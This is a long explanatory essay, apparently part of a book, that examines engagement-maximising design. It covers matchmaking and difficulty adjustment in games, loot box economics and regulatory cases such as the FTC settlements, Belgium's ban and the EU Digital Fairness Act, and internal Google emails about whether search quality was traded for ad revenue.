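Most matchmaking software pairs people of similar skill, on the assumption that players enjoy a close contest. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), most of whom worked for the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), questioned that assumption in *EOMM*. They designed "engagement optimized matchmaking", which pairs players so that as few as possible quit.

In data from one of EA's games, the share of players who stopped playing for at least seven days after a match depended heavily on their last three results.

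| Last three results | Share who stopped |
|---|---|
| Draw-loss-win, loss-loss-win, loss-draw-win or three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Draw-loss-loss, loss-win-loss or loss-draw-loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win-win-loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

Players who had just won after two losses were less likely to stop playing than players who had won three times in a row, perhaps because constant winning gets dull.

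The algorithm has four steps:

1. It estimates the chance of a win, loss or draw for every possible pair of waiting players, using skill ratings based on their past results.
2. It predicts how likely each player would be to quit after each result, given that player's recent matches.
3. It combines these figures into one risk for each pair.
4. It treats the players as points and joins every two with a line that carries the pair's risk. It then picks the set of lines that includes each player exactly once and has the lowest total.

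The calculation in the third step is

risk of a pair = sum over results of (chance of the result × both players' risks of quitting after it)

Suppose four people are waiting to be matched. Ann and Bob are strong players who have each lost twice in a row, and Cat and Dan are weaker players who have each won twice in a row. Equal players have an even chance of winning, a strong player beats a weak one 80% of the time, and there are no draws. By EA's figures, Ann's risk of quitting is 2.7% if she wins and 5.1% if she loses. Cat's is 3.7% if she wins and 4.9% if she loses.

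| | Fair: Ann–Bob and Cat–Dan | Unequal: Ann–Cat and Bob–Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for Ann and for Bob | 3.90% each | 3.18% each |
| Risk for Cat and for Dan | 4.30% each | 4.66% each |
| Total | 16.40% | 15.68% |

The algorithm would choose an unequal pairing. (Pairing Ann with Dan and Bob with Cat would lead to the same number of people quitting.) In 10,000 such groups, about 1,568 people would quit instead of 1,640. Fewer people quit because a win does more to keep someone who has been losing than someone who has been winning. Cat and Dan are worse off, since they will probably lose so that Ann and Bob can win.

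### A simulated gain of less than 1%

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation based on 36.9 million one-on-one matches that 1.68 million people played in the first half of 2016. In each round, the software drew a pool of players, paired them, and simulated the results and who quit, meaning who did not play again for eight hours. The table shows how many players stayed per round, averaged over 10,000 rounds.

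| Players in the pool | Stayed: similar skill | Stayed: EA's algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.52 | 51.90 | −1.2% |
| 200 | 103.96 | 104.24 | +0.3% |
| 300 | 156.05 | 157.50 | +0.9% |
| 400 | 207.43 | 209.37 | +0.9% |
| 500 | 259.24 | 261.19 | +0.8% |

The algorithm did worse than skill-based matching in the smallest pool and slightly better in the others. Chen and colleagues calculate that an average gain of 0.7% per match would grow to 15% for people who play 20 matches within eight hours. The simulation did not test this, because it drew new players for each round instead of following the same ones.

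The simulation also favoured the algorithm, because the software chose pairs using a model's predictions of who would quit, and the same model then determined who quit. Real players may not behave as the model predicts. Chen and colleagues do not name the game or show that EA ever used the algorithm on real players.

Under the eight-hour definition, someone who stops at eleven to go to bed counts as quitting, just like someone who stops in frustration. A matchmaker that reduces quitting by this measure might therefore give a frustrated player a better evening, or it might persuade a tired one to play another match. Chen and colleagues also point out that a company could change the algorithm's target to playing time or spending.

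### Somebody has to lose

*Match experiences affect interest* analyses 42 days of server records from the game Everybody's Marble, covering about six million matches and more than 262,000 players. People were more likely to leave after facing much stronger opponents, and less likely to leave after facing weaker opponents than after facing equal ones. The analysis allowed for lasting differences between players, but opponents were not assigned at random, so something else that changed from match to match could explain part of the result.

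A company cannot give everyone a weaker opponent, because that opponent is usually another player. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, a paper in *Management Science* by Mingliu Chen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei, models how a company could best distribute losses over time. In the simplest version of the model, players have either high or low skill and leave only after a run of losses.

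In an early summary of the work, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) say the company's best policy is to take as many low-skilled players as possible who are in no danger of leaving and match them with high-skilled players who are one loss from leaving. The strong players probably win and stay, while the weak players lose but don't yet leave. If there are too many low-skilled players, the company also matches high-skilled players with some low-skilled ones who are close to leaving.

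Games can use computer-controlled opponents, or bots, to take some of the losses that might otherwise discourage human players. In the researchers' simplified model, better matchmaking reduces the number of bots a company needs. Letting people pay for an advantage can also raise overall engagement when most players are low-skilled, because it changes the mix of skill. In some cases, even low-skilled players who pay nothing are better off. The model assumes that players care about losing but not about whether their opponent paid for an advantage.

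The researchers then applied an extended model to 5.4 million past matches from Lichess, an online chess site. They calculated that the best policy would raise engagement by 4 to 6% compared with skill-based matching, or reduce the percentage of bots by 3%. The 2022 summary had put the reduction in bots at 15%. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, presents the findings as a way to keep players for longer. The calculations don't show whether people wanted to play more chess.

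### What Activision has tested and patented

According to the *Matchmaking Series* (2024) from Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, the company's matchmaking software gives most weight to a good connection and a short wait, and also considers skill. In one test in early 2024, Activision gave skill less weight for half of the North American players of Modern Warfare III. Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024) notes that the company did not tell those players.

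After a month, fewer players were returning within 14 days in every skill group except the top tenth, where more returned. About 80% of players were more likely to quit during a match, and one-sided matches became more common for everyone. Activision says players report less fun when more matches are one-sided and more people quit, but it does not publish the survey results or the strength of the link.

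This is consistent with the EA simulation, because giving skill less weight produces more unequal matches but does not direct easy wins to people who have been losing. Activision also tried matching players more closely by skill. That reduced quitting for 90% of players but made the game worse for the best ones, and the company did not adopt it, saying it wanted a balance. The white paper gives no figures on spending, so outsiders cannot tell whether revenue influenced the decision.

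Activision has since moved away from close skill matching in at least one game, Black Ops 7, which it changed in July 2026 to resemble older titles in the series, according to GamesRadar+'s *Activision admits Call of Duty matchmaking used to be better*. But Highton (2026), in *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Doesn't Have Open Matchmaking Playlist*, reports that Modern Warfare 4 launched its multiplayer mode in October without a matchmaking option that ignores skill. Players could show which kind of matchmaking they prefer if a game offered both, although the best players' choice would also affect the weaker players they met.

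An Activision patent, *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games*, describes software that finds an item a player might want but does not own, matches that player with someone who has it, and records whether the player then buys it. The software could also put someone who has just bought a weapon into a match where the weapon works especially well, "giving the player an impression that the particular weapon was a good purchase" (quoted in Gwaltney, 2017, *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking*).

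Showing a player an attractive item is similar to ordinary advertising, but arranging a match to make a purchased item look good is worse, because it misleads players about whether the item was worth the money. The patent is evidence that Activision thought the idea worth protecting, but not that it used the idea. Activision told Gwaltney that a research team working independently of its game studios had filed the "exploratory" patent in 2015, and that the company had not put it into any game.

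### Making the puzzles easier

In a single-player game, the company can help one person win without making another lose. It can do this through dynamic difficulty adjustment, which changes how hard the game is according to how well the player is doing.

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017) reports that EA has used a system for adjusting difficulty in several games. The system represents a player's progress as a network of possible steps, each with a probability, and adjusts the difficulty to keep the player in that network for as long as possible. Engagement rose by up to 9%, while revenue stayed about the same.

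Ascarza and colleagues describe the puzzle game mentioned earlier in much more detail. Its maker ran an experiment with about 330,000 people who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. It randomly gave some of them easier boards, with more special pieces and more pieces of the same colour next to each other. Those who had played less that week got more help. The table shows the first-day results.

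| | Normal boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| People who played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Chance of using an extra tool in a round | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Rounds with a real-money purchase, per 10,000 people | 57 | 69 |

Over 30 days, the group with easier boards played about ten more rounds per person and spent more money. The company had expected people to spend more when the game was harder. Players with easier boards needed fewer tools in each round, but they played more rounds and so had more chances to spend. They were also slightly more likely to pay when they reached a "gate", which makes players wait five days or pay about $1.

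This is good evidence that frustrating players who are close to quitting can be bad for business. It does not show how committed players would respond, and they might put up with harder puzzles and pay for help. In the game's records, harder levels were associated with both more spending and more players quitting.

The experiment also cannot show whether players welcomed the extra play. Some had probably stopped because they were stuck on a level and would have been glad of the help. Others may have lost interest or decided to play less, and the easier boards drew them back too. The experiment measured rounds, return visits and purchases, but players were not asked whether they enjoyed the game more.

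Players have long suspected EA of using difficulty adjustment against them in its sports games. In November 2020 a class action alleged that the company secretly weakened footballers in FIFA's Ultimate Team mode to get people to buy loot boxes, whose contents are decided by chance, in the hope of getting better footballers (PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*). The plaintiffs dropped the case in February 2021. EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* says that the plaintiffs had received technical information and spoken to EA's engineers, and that the technology "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be".

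The plaintiffs' withdrawal makes the denial more credible. EA does own a patent on difficulty adjustment, and Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* summarises its purpose as keeping users engaged for longer. But the denial covers changes to the difficulty of play, not how EA chooses opponents, so it leaves open whether the company has used the 2017 matchmaking algorithm.

### Good design or manipulation?

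Game companies can reasonably object that all this is simply good design, because most players would rather not lose five times in a row or spend a week stuck on one level. Colwell and Glavin (2018), in *Colwell's Castle Defence*, found some support for this in a small test with 30 people. Their game adjusted the number of enemies to how well the player had defended a castle in the previous level, and players' questionnaire answers indicated that this made the game more enjoyable.

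The objection is stronger for puzzles than for matchmaking, where giving one player an easy win means giving another a likely defeat. It also holds only if people who keep playing are enjoying themselves. Companies could check whether they are, and a company's willingness to check would help show whether it is serving players or manipulating them.

One test is whether the method still works when players know about it. Many people choose an "easy" setting, so a puzzle game could tell players when it has made a level easier and let them refuse. If they keep playing just as much, the company loses nothing by being honest. In a competitive game, telling players that a win was arranged might spoil it, because much of the pleasure comes from believing they earned it. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. Activision, for example, tries to stop people from playing badly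 on purpose to get easier opponents. But a company can tell players that it considers their losing streaks or purchases without publishing the formula.

Companies can also ask players to rate their matches. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues cite an earlier project that used ratings from Ghost Recon Online players to train a model to predict enjoyment, but they doubt that such a system could collect enough answers. The ratings would need to cover players in Cat's and Dan's position as well as Ann's and Bob's. Otherwise, a company could report that players on losing streaks enjoyed their matches more, while leaving out the opponents it had chosen to lose to them.

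Even good ratings would not show whether someone played for too long. To find out, a company could randomly assign players to different matchmaking or difficulty settings, then ask them the next day whether they had stopped when they meant to and whether they regretted anything they bought. If one group played more without regretting more, that would support the companies' defence, but if regret rose with playing time, that would suggest the settings were keeping people from stopping when they wanted to.

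## Free-to-play games: loot boxes, timers and spending

Matchmaking and easier puzzles can keep people playing, but the company has to sell them something. Many free-to-play games sell items in ways that make the price hard to judge or make waiting unattractive.

### Paying for a chance

A loot box has random contents, which the buyer sees only after paying. If a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the sword a player wants, players who keep buying until they get it will spend $200 on 100 boxes, on average. The chance of still not having the sword after *n* boxes is 0.99ⁿ.

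| Boxes opened | Money spent | Buyers still without the sword |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 | 90% |
| 69 | $138 | 50% |
| 100 | $200 | 37% |
| 200 | $400 | 13% |
| 300 | $600 | 5% |

Half of buyers therefore need 69 boxes or more, and about 37% still lack the sword after 100. Someone who has opened 60 boxes without getting it still needs another 100 on average, because earlier failures do not improve the odds. If a shop sold the sword for $200, buyers would at least know the price in advance.

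Many games limit bad luck by guaranteeing the prize after a certain number of failures. If the hundredth box always contains the sword, nobody pays more than $200 for it and the average cost falls to about $127. But the guarantee also gives people a reason to continue. A player who values the sword at $50 should not buy the first box. If they have opened 80 without finding it, though, the sword is at most 20 boxes away and will cost another $36 on average, so it makes sense to continue. Without the guarantee, they would do better to stop.

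Loot-box guarantees can be hard to understand, as in the free adventure game Genshin Impact. The FTC's complaint describes time-limited "Event Banners", each featuring a desirable "5-star" hero. In a typical banner, according to the FTC, each box had a 0.3% chance of containing the featured hero and a 0.3% chance of containing a different 5-star hero. The game guaranteed a 5-star hero within 90 boxes, but half the time it was not the featured one, and the player might then need up to 90 more boxes to get that hero, according to the law firm Reed Smith's account of the complaint.

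The worst case was therefore 180 boxes. The company put the overall chance of getting any 5-star hero at 1.6% per box, counting the guarantee, or one in every 62.5 boxes. If half of players get the featured hero as their first 5-star hero and the rest get it as their second, they need about 94 boxes on average. A player who had read only about the guarantee of a 5-star hero within 90 boxes could easily have thought that 90 was the most they would need to get the featured one.

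### Timers, streaks, deadlines and coins

An energy timer limits how much someone can play before they have to wait or pay. A game might give players five lives and restore one every half-hour. The "gate" in Ascarza and colleagues' puzzle game works similarly. A timer gives people who are playing on impulse a chance to leave, much like the pause that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding to a feed. The company then sells a way around the pause, which may appeal most to people who find it hard to stop.

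Daily login streaks work in the opposite direction, by penalising players for staying away. Suppose a game gives 10 coins on the first day, 20 on the second and so on, but restarts at 10 if the player misses a day. A player who misses the seventh day loses that day's 70 coins and gets 10 instead of 80 on the next visit. The penalty grows with the streak, so some people will open the game only to keep the streak going.

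A limited-time offer restricts how long players can wait before buying. In Genshin Impact, players could get a featured hero only during that hero's event. Someone who would normally think about a large purchase for a week may have to decide before the event ends.

With in-game currencies, players spend real money on coins and then spend the coins on items. If 1,000 coins cost $10 and a costume costs 800 coins, the buyer spends $10 and has 200 coins left over, which may not be enough for anything else. The costume has cost $8 if they later use those coins and $10 if they never do. The FTC alleged that Genshin Impact made real prices harder to work out by using several currencies with different exchange rates. *Life inside a video game* (Lo and Mora, 2026), written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that such currencies make it hard for players to keep track of what they spend.

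### Who pays

Most players of free-to-play games pay nothing. Ilkka Paananen, head of the Finnish company Supercell, says around 95% of its monthly players play for free, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026). Spending is also uneven among those who buy. In 2021 Close and colleagues pooled surveys of 7,767 loot box buyers and found that the top 5% of spenders, who paid more than $100 a month, accounted for about half of the spending.

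Paananen uses the 95% figure to argue that making it harder for the minority to pay would mean fewer free games for everyone. That may well be true, but other people's free play then depends on a small group's spending, so it matters whether that group can afford it. Close and colleagues found that heavy spending on loot boxes was linked to gambling problems but not to higher earnings.

Other surveys have found the same link with gambling. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, asked 7,422 gamers what they spent and assessed the severity of their gambling problems. Spending on loot boxes statistically accounted for about 5% of the variation in gambling problems (eta squared = 0.054). Other in-game purchases accounted for only about 0.4% (eta squared = 0.004), so heavy spending in general does not fully explain the link.

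People with strong feelings about loot boxes may have been more likely to join that survey. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore repeated it with 1,172 gamers who joined without knowing its purpose. The result was almost the same, at 0.051. A 2021 meta-analysis by Garea and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26, equivalent to about 7% of the variation.

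These effects are modest, but *Beyond loot boxes*, a study of gambling-like features in games, notes that researchers often treat effects above 0.04 as potentially large enough to concern a clinician. The link is well established, but its cause has not been established.

### Cause or attraction?

Loot boxes might lead to gambling problems by getting people used to paying for a chance to win. People who already have gambling problems might instead buy more loot boxes because the boxes resemble gambling. Something else, such as impulsiveness, could also lead people both to buy loot boxes and to develop gambling problems. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

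*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* examined spending in the online game Heroes of the Storm after its makers removed loot boxes. People with gambling problems spent significantly less after the change, and the reduction was larger for those with more severe problems. This suggests that the boxes themselves attracted them, because people who simply spent too much on everything in games should have kept spending on other items. The evidence is fragile because the result was no longer statistically significant in some analyses after correction for multiple comparisons. The study also had no comparison group, so other changes to the game could have affected spending.

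The result does not show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them. To find out, researchers would need to follow people from before they bought their first box. Either way, a company that sells loot boxes takes more money from people with gambling problems. Removing the boxes would save those people money, and could also prevent new cases if the boxes cause the problems.

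### Charges that players did not intend

The clearest cases of unwanted spending do not involve chance. In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes the shooting game Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million to settle two sets of FTC allegations. The settlement included a $275 million penalty over children's privacy and $245 million for refunds over purchases.

The FTC alleged that Fortnite's confusing and inconsistent buttons led people to buy items with a single press. According to Newser, players could be charged while waking the game from sleep mode, or by pressing a nearby button while trying to look at an item. Children could also buy things without a parent's consent. The FTC also alleged that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed unauthorised charges with their credit card companies, so they could lose access to everything they had already bought.

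When it settled, Epic said that the way the law was applied had changed and that long-standing industry practices were no longer enough. The order, which became final in 2023, bars Epic from charging people without their clear consent or locking accounts over disputed charges.

The FTC sent 629,344 refunds in December 2024, averaging about $114 each. In June 2025 it sent another 969,173 payments worth more than $126 million, or about $130 each. The two rounds came to about $198 million, according to Fortune (2025), leaving roughly $47 million to distribute. The number of claims suggests that unwanted charges were common, but it is not an exact count, since some people probably claimed for purchases they merely regretted and others probably never claimed.

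A player who meant to look at a costume and bought it by accident has not shown that they wanted it. The purchase still counts as revenue, so a company that used A/B tests to find the button layout that earned the most could easily adopt the more confusing version.

### Misleading odds

Players of Genshin Impact opened loot boxes deliberately, but the FTC alleged that they did not know what they were likely to pay. The agency announced a settlement in January 2025 with the game's publisher, Cognosphere, which does business as HoYoverse. The FTC said that the game was free to download, but that players could not get far without a team of heroes. They could try to win the most desirable heroes only by buying loot boxes, which were sold only for virtual currency. Players commonly spent hundreds of dollars to get a single 5-star prize.

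The FTC accused HoYoverse of deceiving players about the odds and likely cost of loot boxes, and of treating children unfairly through its confusing currencies and its marketing. It also alleged that the company had unlawfully collected children's personal information. PC Gamer's *FTC says Genshin Impact 'deceived children'* reports that the company agreed to pay $20 million and stop selling loot boxes to children. The ban applies to players under 16 who don't have a parent's consent. The company must also disclose the odds and exchange rates, and let people buy boxes directly with real money. ESRB, the American body that gives games their age ratings, says the company must also delete data.

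HoYoverse replied in a statement carried by Bleeding Cool that many of the allegations were inaccurate, that it had designed the game for older teenagers and adults, and that it had settled because it valued players' trust. Neither this case nor the Fortnite one went to trial, so no court decided whether the FTC's account was right. But the published odds and how the guarantee worked are easier to check than a company's intentions, and they support the charge that players would have struggled to work out the price.

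A price in dollars shows players what one box costs, and accurate odds let them estimate what the hero will cost, if they can do the arithmetic. Neither remedy would do much for a player who understands both figures and still cannot stop buying.

### Playing time and well-being

Some governments have instead tried to limit how long people play. In 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online play on most days and three hours on public holidays. In a 2023 study, Zendle and colleagues examined about seven billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no credible evidence that heavy play had fallen.

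The records did not identify which players were children, so adults' play could have masked a fall in children's play. They also covered only part of the industry and predated 2021, when China cut the allowance to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The study is therefore evidence that the first rules did not reduce heavy play overall, but weaker evidence that no limit on children can work.

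A general reduction in playing time might also do little good. Vuorre and colleagues (2022) compared surveys of 38,935 players across seven games, taken over six weeks, with the companies' own records of playing time. They found that playing time had little or no effect on well-being. People's reasons for playing mattered more, since those who wanted to play felt better than those who felt they had to.

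When games consoles were scarce in Japan during the pandemic, shops used lotteries to decide who could buy one. Because the winners were chosen by chance, Egami and colleagues (2024) could separate the effect of having a console from differences between the people who wanted one. They found that owning a console and playing more improved mental well-being.

Together, the two studies are good evidence against the idea that hours of play are harmful in themselves, but we can't learn much from them about mobile games built around timers and loot boxes. Most of the games in Vuorre and colleagues' study charged an upfront price, and the Japanese study was about consoles. Averages can also hide a minority who lose sleep or neglect their work.

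As with social media, the complaint that people play for longer than they want does not depend on whether playing harms their well-being, but it needs evidence like that from Allcott and colleagues' experiment with self-set limits. The complaint about spending does not depend on well-being either. Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022), in *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*, surveyed 2,728 people who played games with loot boxes and found no link between spending and well-being, but a player who pays $114 by accident has still lost the money.

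### Belgium's ban

Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that selling loot boxes without a licence was illegal gambling. Some publishers complied, including EA, which stopped selling Belgian players the currency used to buy random packs of footballers in its FIFA games. But in 2022 the researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82 still made money from random rewards.

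Most of the leading games did not comply with Belgium's loot box ban, so the case cannot show whether an enforced ban would reduce overspending or gambling problems. The ban may have made things worse for players who trusted it, since a parent could reasonably have assumed that the games on sale complied. Companies that obeyed also lost sales to those that did not. The Belgian case is mainly evidence that a ban needs an authority able to check thousands of games and punish companies based in other countries.

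### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed such a system on 11 November 2026. Its Digital Fairness Act would apply directly in all 27 member states and cover any company that sells to consumers there, wherever it is based (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could itself investigate a company and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

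The proposal would ban paid loot boxes for under-18s, along with purchases that help a player win or progress (Petrov, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*). Paid currencies would be off for minors until a parent approved them. Adults could still buy loot boxes, but games would have to show the odds and offer a simple way to switch the boxes off. Adults could also turn off engagement streaks and notifications they had not triggered.

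The difference between the two kinds of switch matters because people tend to leave settings as they find them, as Meta's users did with hidden like counts. If adults do the same with loot boxes, few will use the new switch, and many who would benefit from it will miss out. It could still help people who know they have a problem, provided they cannot turn the boxes back on in a weak moment. The default for children's currencies would probably have a much larger effect.

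Games would also have to show what an item costs in real money. Paananen objects that players buy currency at different prices, through bundles and offers, so any figure in euros is "a guess". The draft ignores bulk bonuses and promotions when calculating the price. If 1,000 coins normally cost €10 and a €50 bundle contains 6,000, a 1,000-coin item would be shown at €10, although someone who bought the bundle paid €8.33. The figure would sometimes be too high, but it would not be too low and would be easy to compare with other prices.

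The industry's objection to the age rules is harder to answer. Two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, read the proposal as treating every game rated below 18 as directed at children. Since June 2026 PEGI, the European age-rating system, has rated games that sell paid random items 16 or higher, which moved EA Sports FC up from 3. If the trade bodies are right, Petrov points out, a game rated 16 because it sells loot boxes would be banned from selling them. However, the draft treats a rating as one piece of evidence about a game's audience, along with marketing and account data, so regulators may not decide that a game is directed at children from its rating alone.

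The trade bodies call the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". The British trade body Ukie says that blanket restrictions take decisions away from parents. The loot box ban would do this, but parents would still decide whether a child could use paid currency. BEUC welcomed the proposal, although its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had called for paid loot boxes and premium currencies to be banned for everyone.

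National consumer authorities are also acting under existing law. In September 2026 they began a joint action over how companies sell in-game currencies, naming Supercell and King, the maker of Candy Crush Saga, among others. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the proposed new rules, which would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Even if they agreed on a text early in 2027, companies would probably not have to comply until 2028.

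## Google Search: have results got worse to sell ads?

People who search the web usually want to find an answer and leave, whereas someone playing a game may want to spend a long evening on it. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it shown beside search results. Critics claim that the company has let those results get worse so that people search more and click on more ads.

The claim is that results have got worse, that Google chose this to increase revenue, and that people kept using Google anyway. Each part needs its own evidence. Results could get worse because spammers are winning, for example, and people could stay because other search engines are no better.

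### Why the number of searches is a poor target

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an A/B test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The bug gave some users very poor results. Those users made over 10% more searches each, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. Microsoft judged Bing's progress partly by its share of all searches and by revenue, so the bug looked like an improvement by those measures.

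People searched more because their first attempt had failed. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads had become more relevant compared with the results around them. If searches rose by 10% and revenue by 30%, revenue per search rose by about 18% (1.30/1.10), so the extra clicks on ads probably added more revenue than the extra searches.

To explain what went wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches into three parts:

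searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

A session starts with a search and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Better results should bring people back for more sessions but reduce the number of searches they need in each. The invented figures below show how the total number of searches can mislead.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Searches per session | Searches per month |
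|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Worse results, first month | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Worse results, once people start going elsewhere | 1,000 | 8 | 2.2 | 17,600 |

A two-week test would detect only the increase. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend judging changes mainly by sessions per user. They favour reducing searches per session only if people still complete their task, because a person who searches once may have given up rather than found the answer.

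Sessions per user is a better target, but it also rises when someone discovers an hour later that the answer was wrong and searches again. It works best when dissatisfied people can go elsewhere. Kohavi and colleagues compare poor results to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers leave for a competitor. Bing had a much larger competitor, whereas Google handles about 90% of searches by its own account. If people don't leave Google when results get worse, sessions per user may not fall.

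### Have the results got worse?

The best-known study of the complaint is *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024) by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues at German universities. For a year they monitored the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They were looking for affiliate marketing, in which a website earns a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. This rewards websites for producing many pages that rank well, whether or not anybody has tested the product.

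Only a small share of product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, but most of the reviews that the search engines returned did. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. All the search engines returned pages from large spam campaigns.

This is good evidence that people looking for reviews get a poor selection of those available, but weak evidence of a long decline, because one year of data cannot show whether results were better in 2015. Product reviews also attract unusually heavy spam, so the findings may not apply to searches for train timetables or symptoms.

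The findings also do not point to Google's advertising business as the cause. TechSpot's *Who is Prabhakar Raghavan and why is he accused of killing Google* notes that the study did not identify a particular culprit, and that Google did better than the other two search engines in several key areas. Its better performance is only limited evidence that it did not sacrifice quality for revenue. DuckDuckGo takes many of its results from Bing, so the study came close to comparing Google with a single competitor, which also sells ads.

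Since 2024 Google has placed AI-written summaries above many of its results, which makes quality harder to measure. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They also stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

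Those figures are bad for websites that depend on visitors from Google, but they could be good or bad for the person searching. People may leave at once because the summary answered their question or because they believed a wrong answer. Google did not choose at random which searches got a summary, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of questions people asked. Google called Pew's methodology flawed. To learn whether summaries improve the service, researchers would need to show or hide them at random and check whether people came away with correct answers.

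The public evidence therefore supports complaints about spam in some kinds of search more strongly than the claim that Google's results have got worse overall. Establishing the broader claim would require applying the same test to Google's results every year since the 2010s, and no public study has done this.

### The 2019 "Code Yellow"

Most of the evidence about Google's motives comes from an antitrust case in which the US Justice Department accused the company of illegally maintaining its search monopoly. The 2023 trial made public emails from 2019, when Google's advertising business was falling short of its targets.

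Google says it keeps the people who rank ordinary ("organic") results apart from those who sell ads. On 5 February 2019 two advertising executives, Jerry Dischler and Shiv Venkataraman, declared a "Code Yellow", an internal emergency that takes priority over other work. According to an email in the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement* (2024), they had seen "steady weakness in the daily numbers" and expected to end the quarter significantly behind. One reason they gave was that the number of searches was growing more slowly than forecast.

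Google reassigned engineers from its search team and its Chrome browser team for seven weeks to find out why. According to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads*, a Bloomberg report from the trial, Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote to other executives that his team was "getting too close to the money" and too involved with ads for the good of the product. He did not object to attracting more users or searches, but worried "that growth is all we are thinking about".

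In early February, Gomes and two colleagues on the search team, Shashi Thakur and Nick Fox, had already discussed what chasing growth might involve, according to *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024) by the technology writer Ed Zitron. Thakur argued that the team could not steer usage as precisely as the advertising side wanted without "hacking engagement", which would mean giving up work on helping people finish their searches quickly. Fox replied that search was the company's source of revenue and that such requests might be "the new reality" of their jobs.

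When the emergency ended in March, Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, credited "heroic" engineering with closing the revenue gap. But he complained that "core query softness continues without mitigation", meaning the number of searches was still disappointing. He called for "drastic steps".

Gomes drafted an angry answer. He wrote that Google could easily raise the number of searches for a short time in "user negative ways", such as turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements, or putting suggestions for narrower searches all over the page. According to Zitron, he added that he was "deeply deeply uncomfortable with this". He showed the draft to colleagues but never sent it.

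In court Gomes said that he was describing things Google would never do. He also testified that he had never liked the number of searches as a metric, because a better product should help people find answers quickly. He and Raghavan met and agreed to replace it with a count of *groups* of searches. Depending on how Google forms the groups, three searches for the same recipe might count as one, which would remove much of the incentive to make people search again.

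About a year later Raghavan took over search and Gomes moved to a job in education. Raghavan ran search until 2024, when he became Google's chief technologist.

### Did the pressure change the results?

Zitron writes that Google's finance and advertising teams "actively worked to make Google worse to make the company more money", and that Raghavan's promotion completed their victory. His main evidence is an update to the ranking software in March 2019, shortly before the Code Yellow ended. After it, some websites that Google had earlier pushed down the results, including for spam, regained visitors. Zitron infers that Google had undone protections against low-quality pages to meet its targets, though he says he is "guessing".

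Google called this "baseless speculation" in a statement to Search Engine Roundtable (2024), a website that covers the search industry. It said that it had designed the update to improve results without rolling back quality or spam protection, and that ads do not affect organic results. It also quoted Gomes's testimony that Google could directly increase the number of searches only by improving search. That is hard to reconcile with his draft email, which listed several other ways to increase the number in the short term. He may have meant lasting growth in his testimony, but he was more candid in the email, since he wrote it for colleagues and not for a court.

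Zitron's *In Response To Google* (2024) cites a finding by the company Sistrix that 75% of the websites that gained from the March update had lost out in updates during 2018. This shows that Google partly reversed its earlier judgements of those sites, but not that the sites were bad. The figure would be the same if Google had wrongly demoted many decent websites and was correcting the mistake. Roger Montti, a journalist whose articles Zitron cites, wrote that a true rollback was "highly unlikely".

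Zitron's other addition is a 2019 email in which Dischler asked whether it was "worth reconsidering a rollback" and requested "scrappy tactical tweaks" that would increase searches. The advertising side was plainly asking for product changes, but Dischler sent the request to the head of Chrome, and one of his suggestions was to leave more space around the search box on the new tab page. That might lead more people to search instead of clicking on something else, without changing the quality of the results.

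Raghavan's complaint also counts against Zitron's theory. Raghavan wrote it after the March update and said the number of searches had not recovered. If Google had worsened its results to make people search more, the plan had not worked by then, although an effect could have appeared later.

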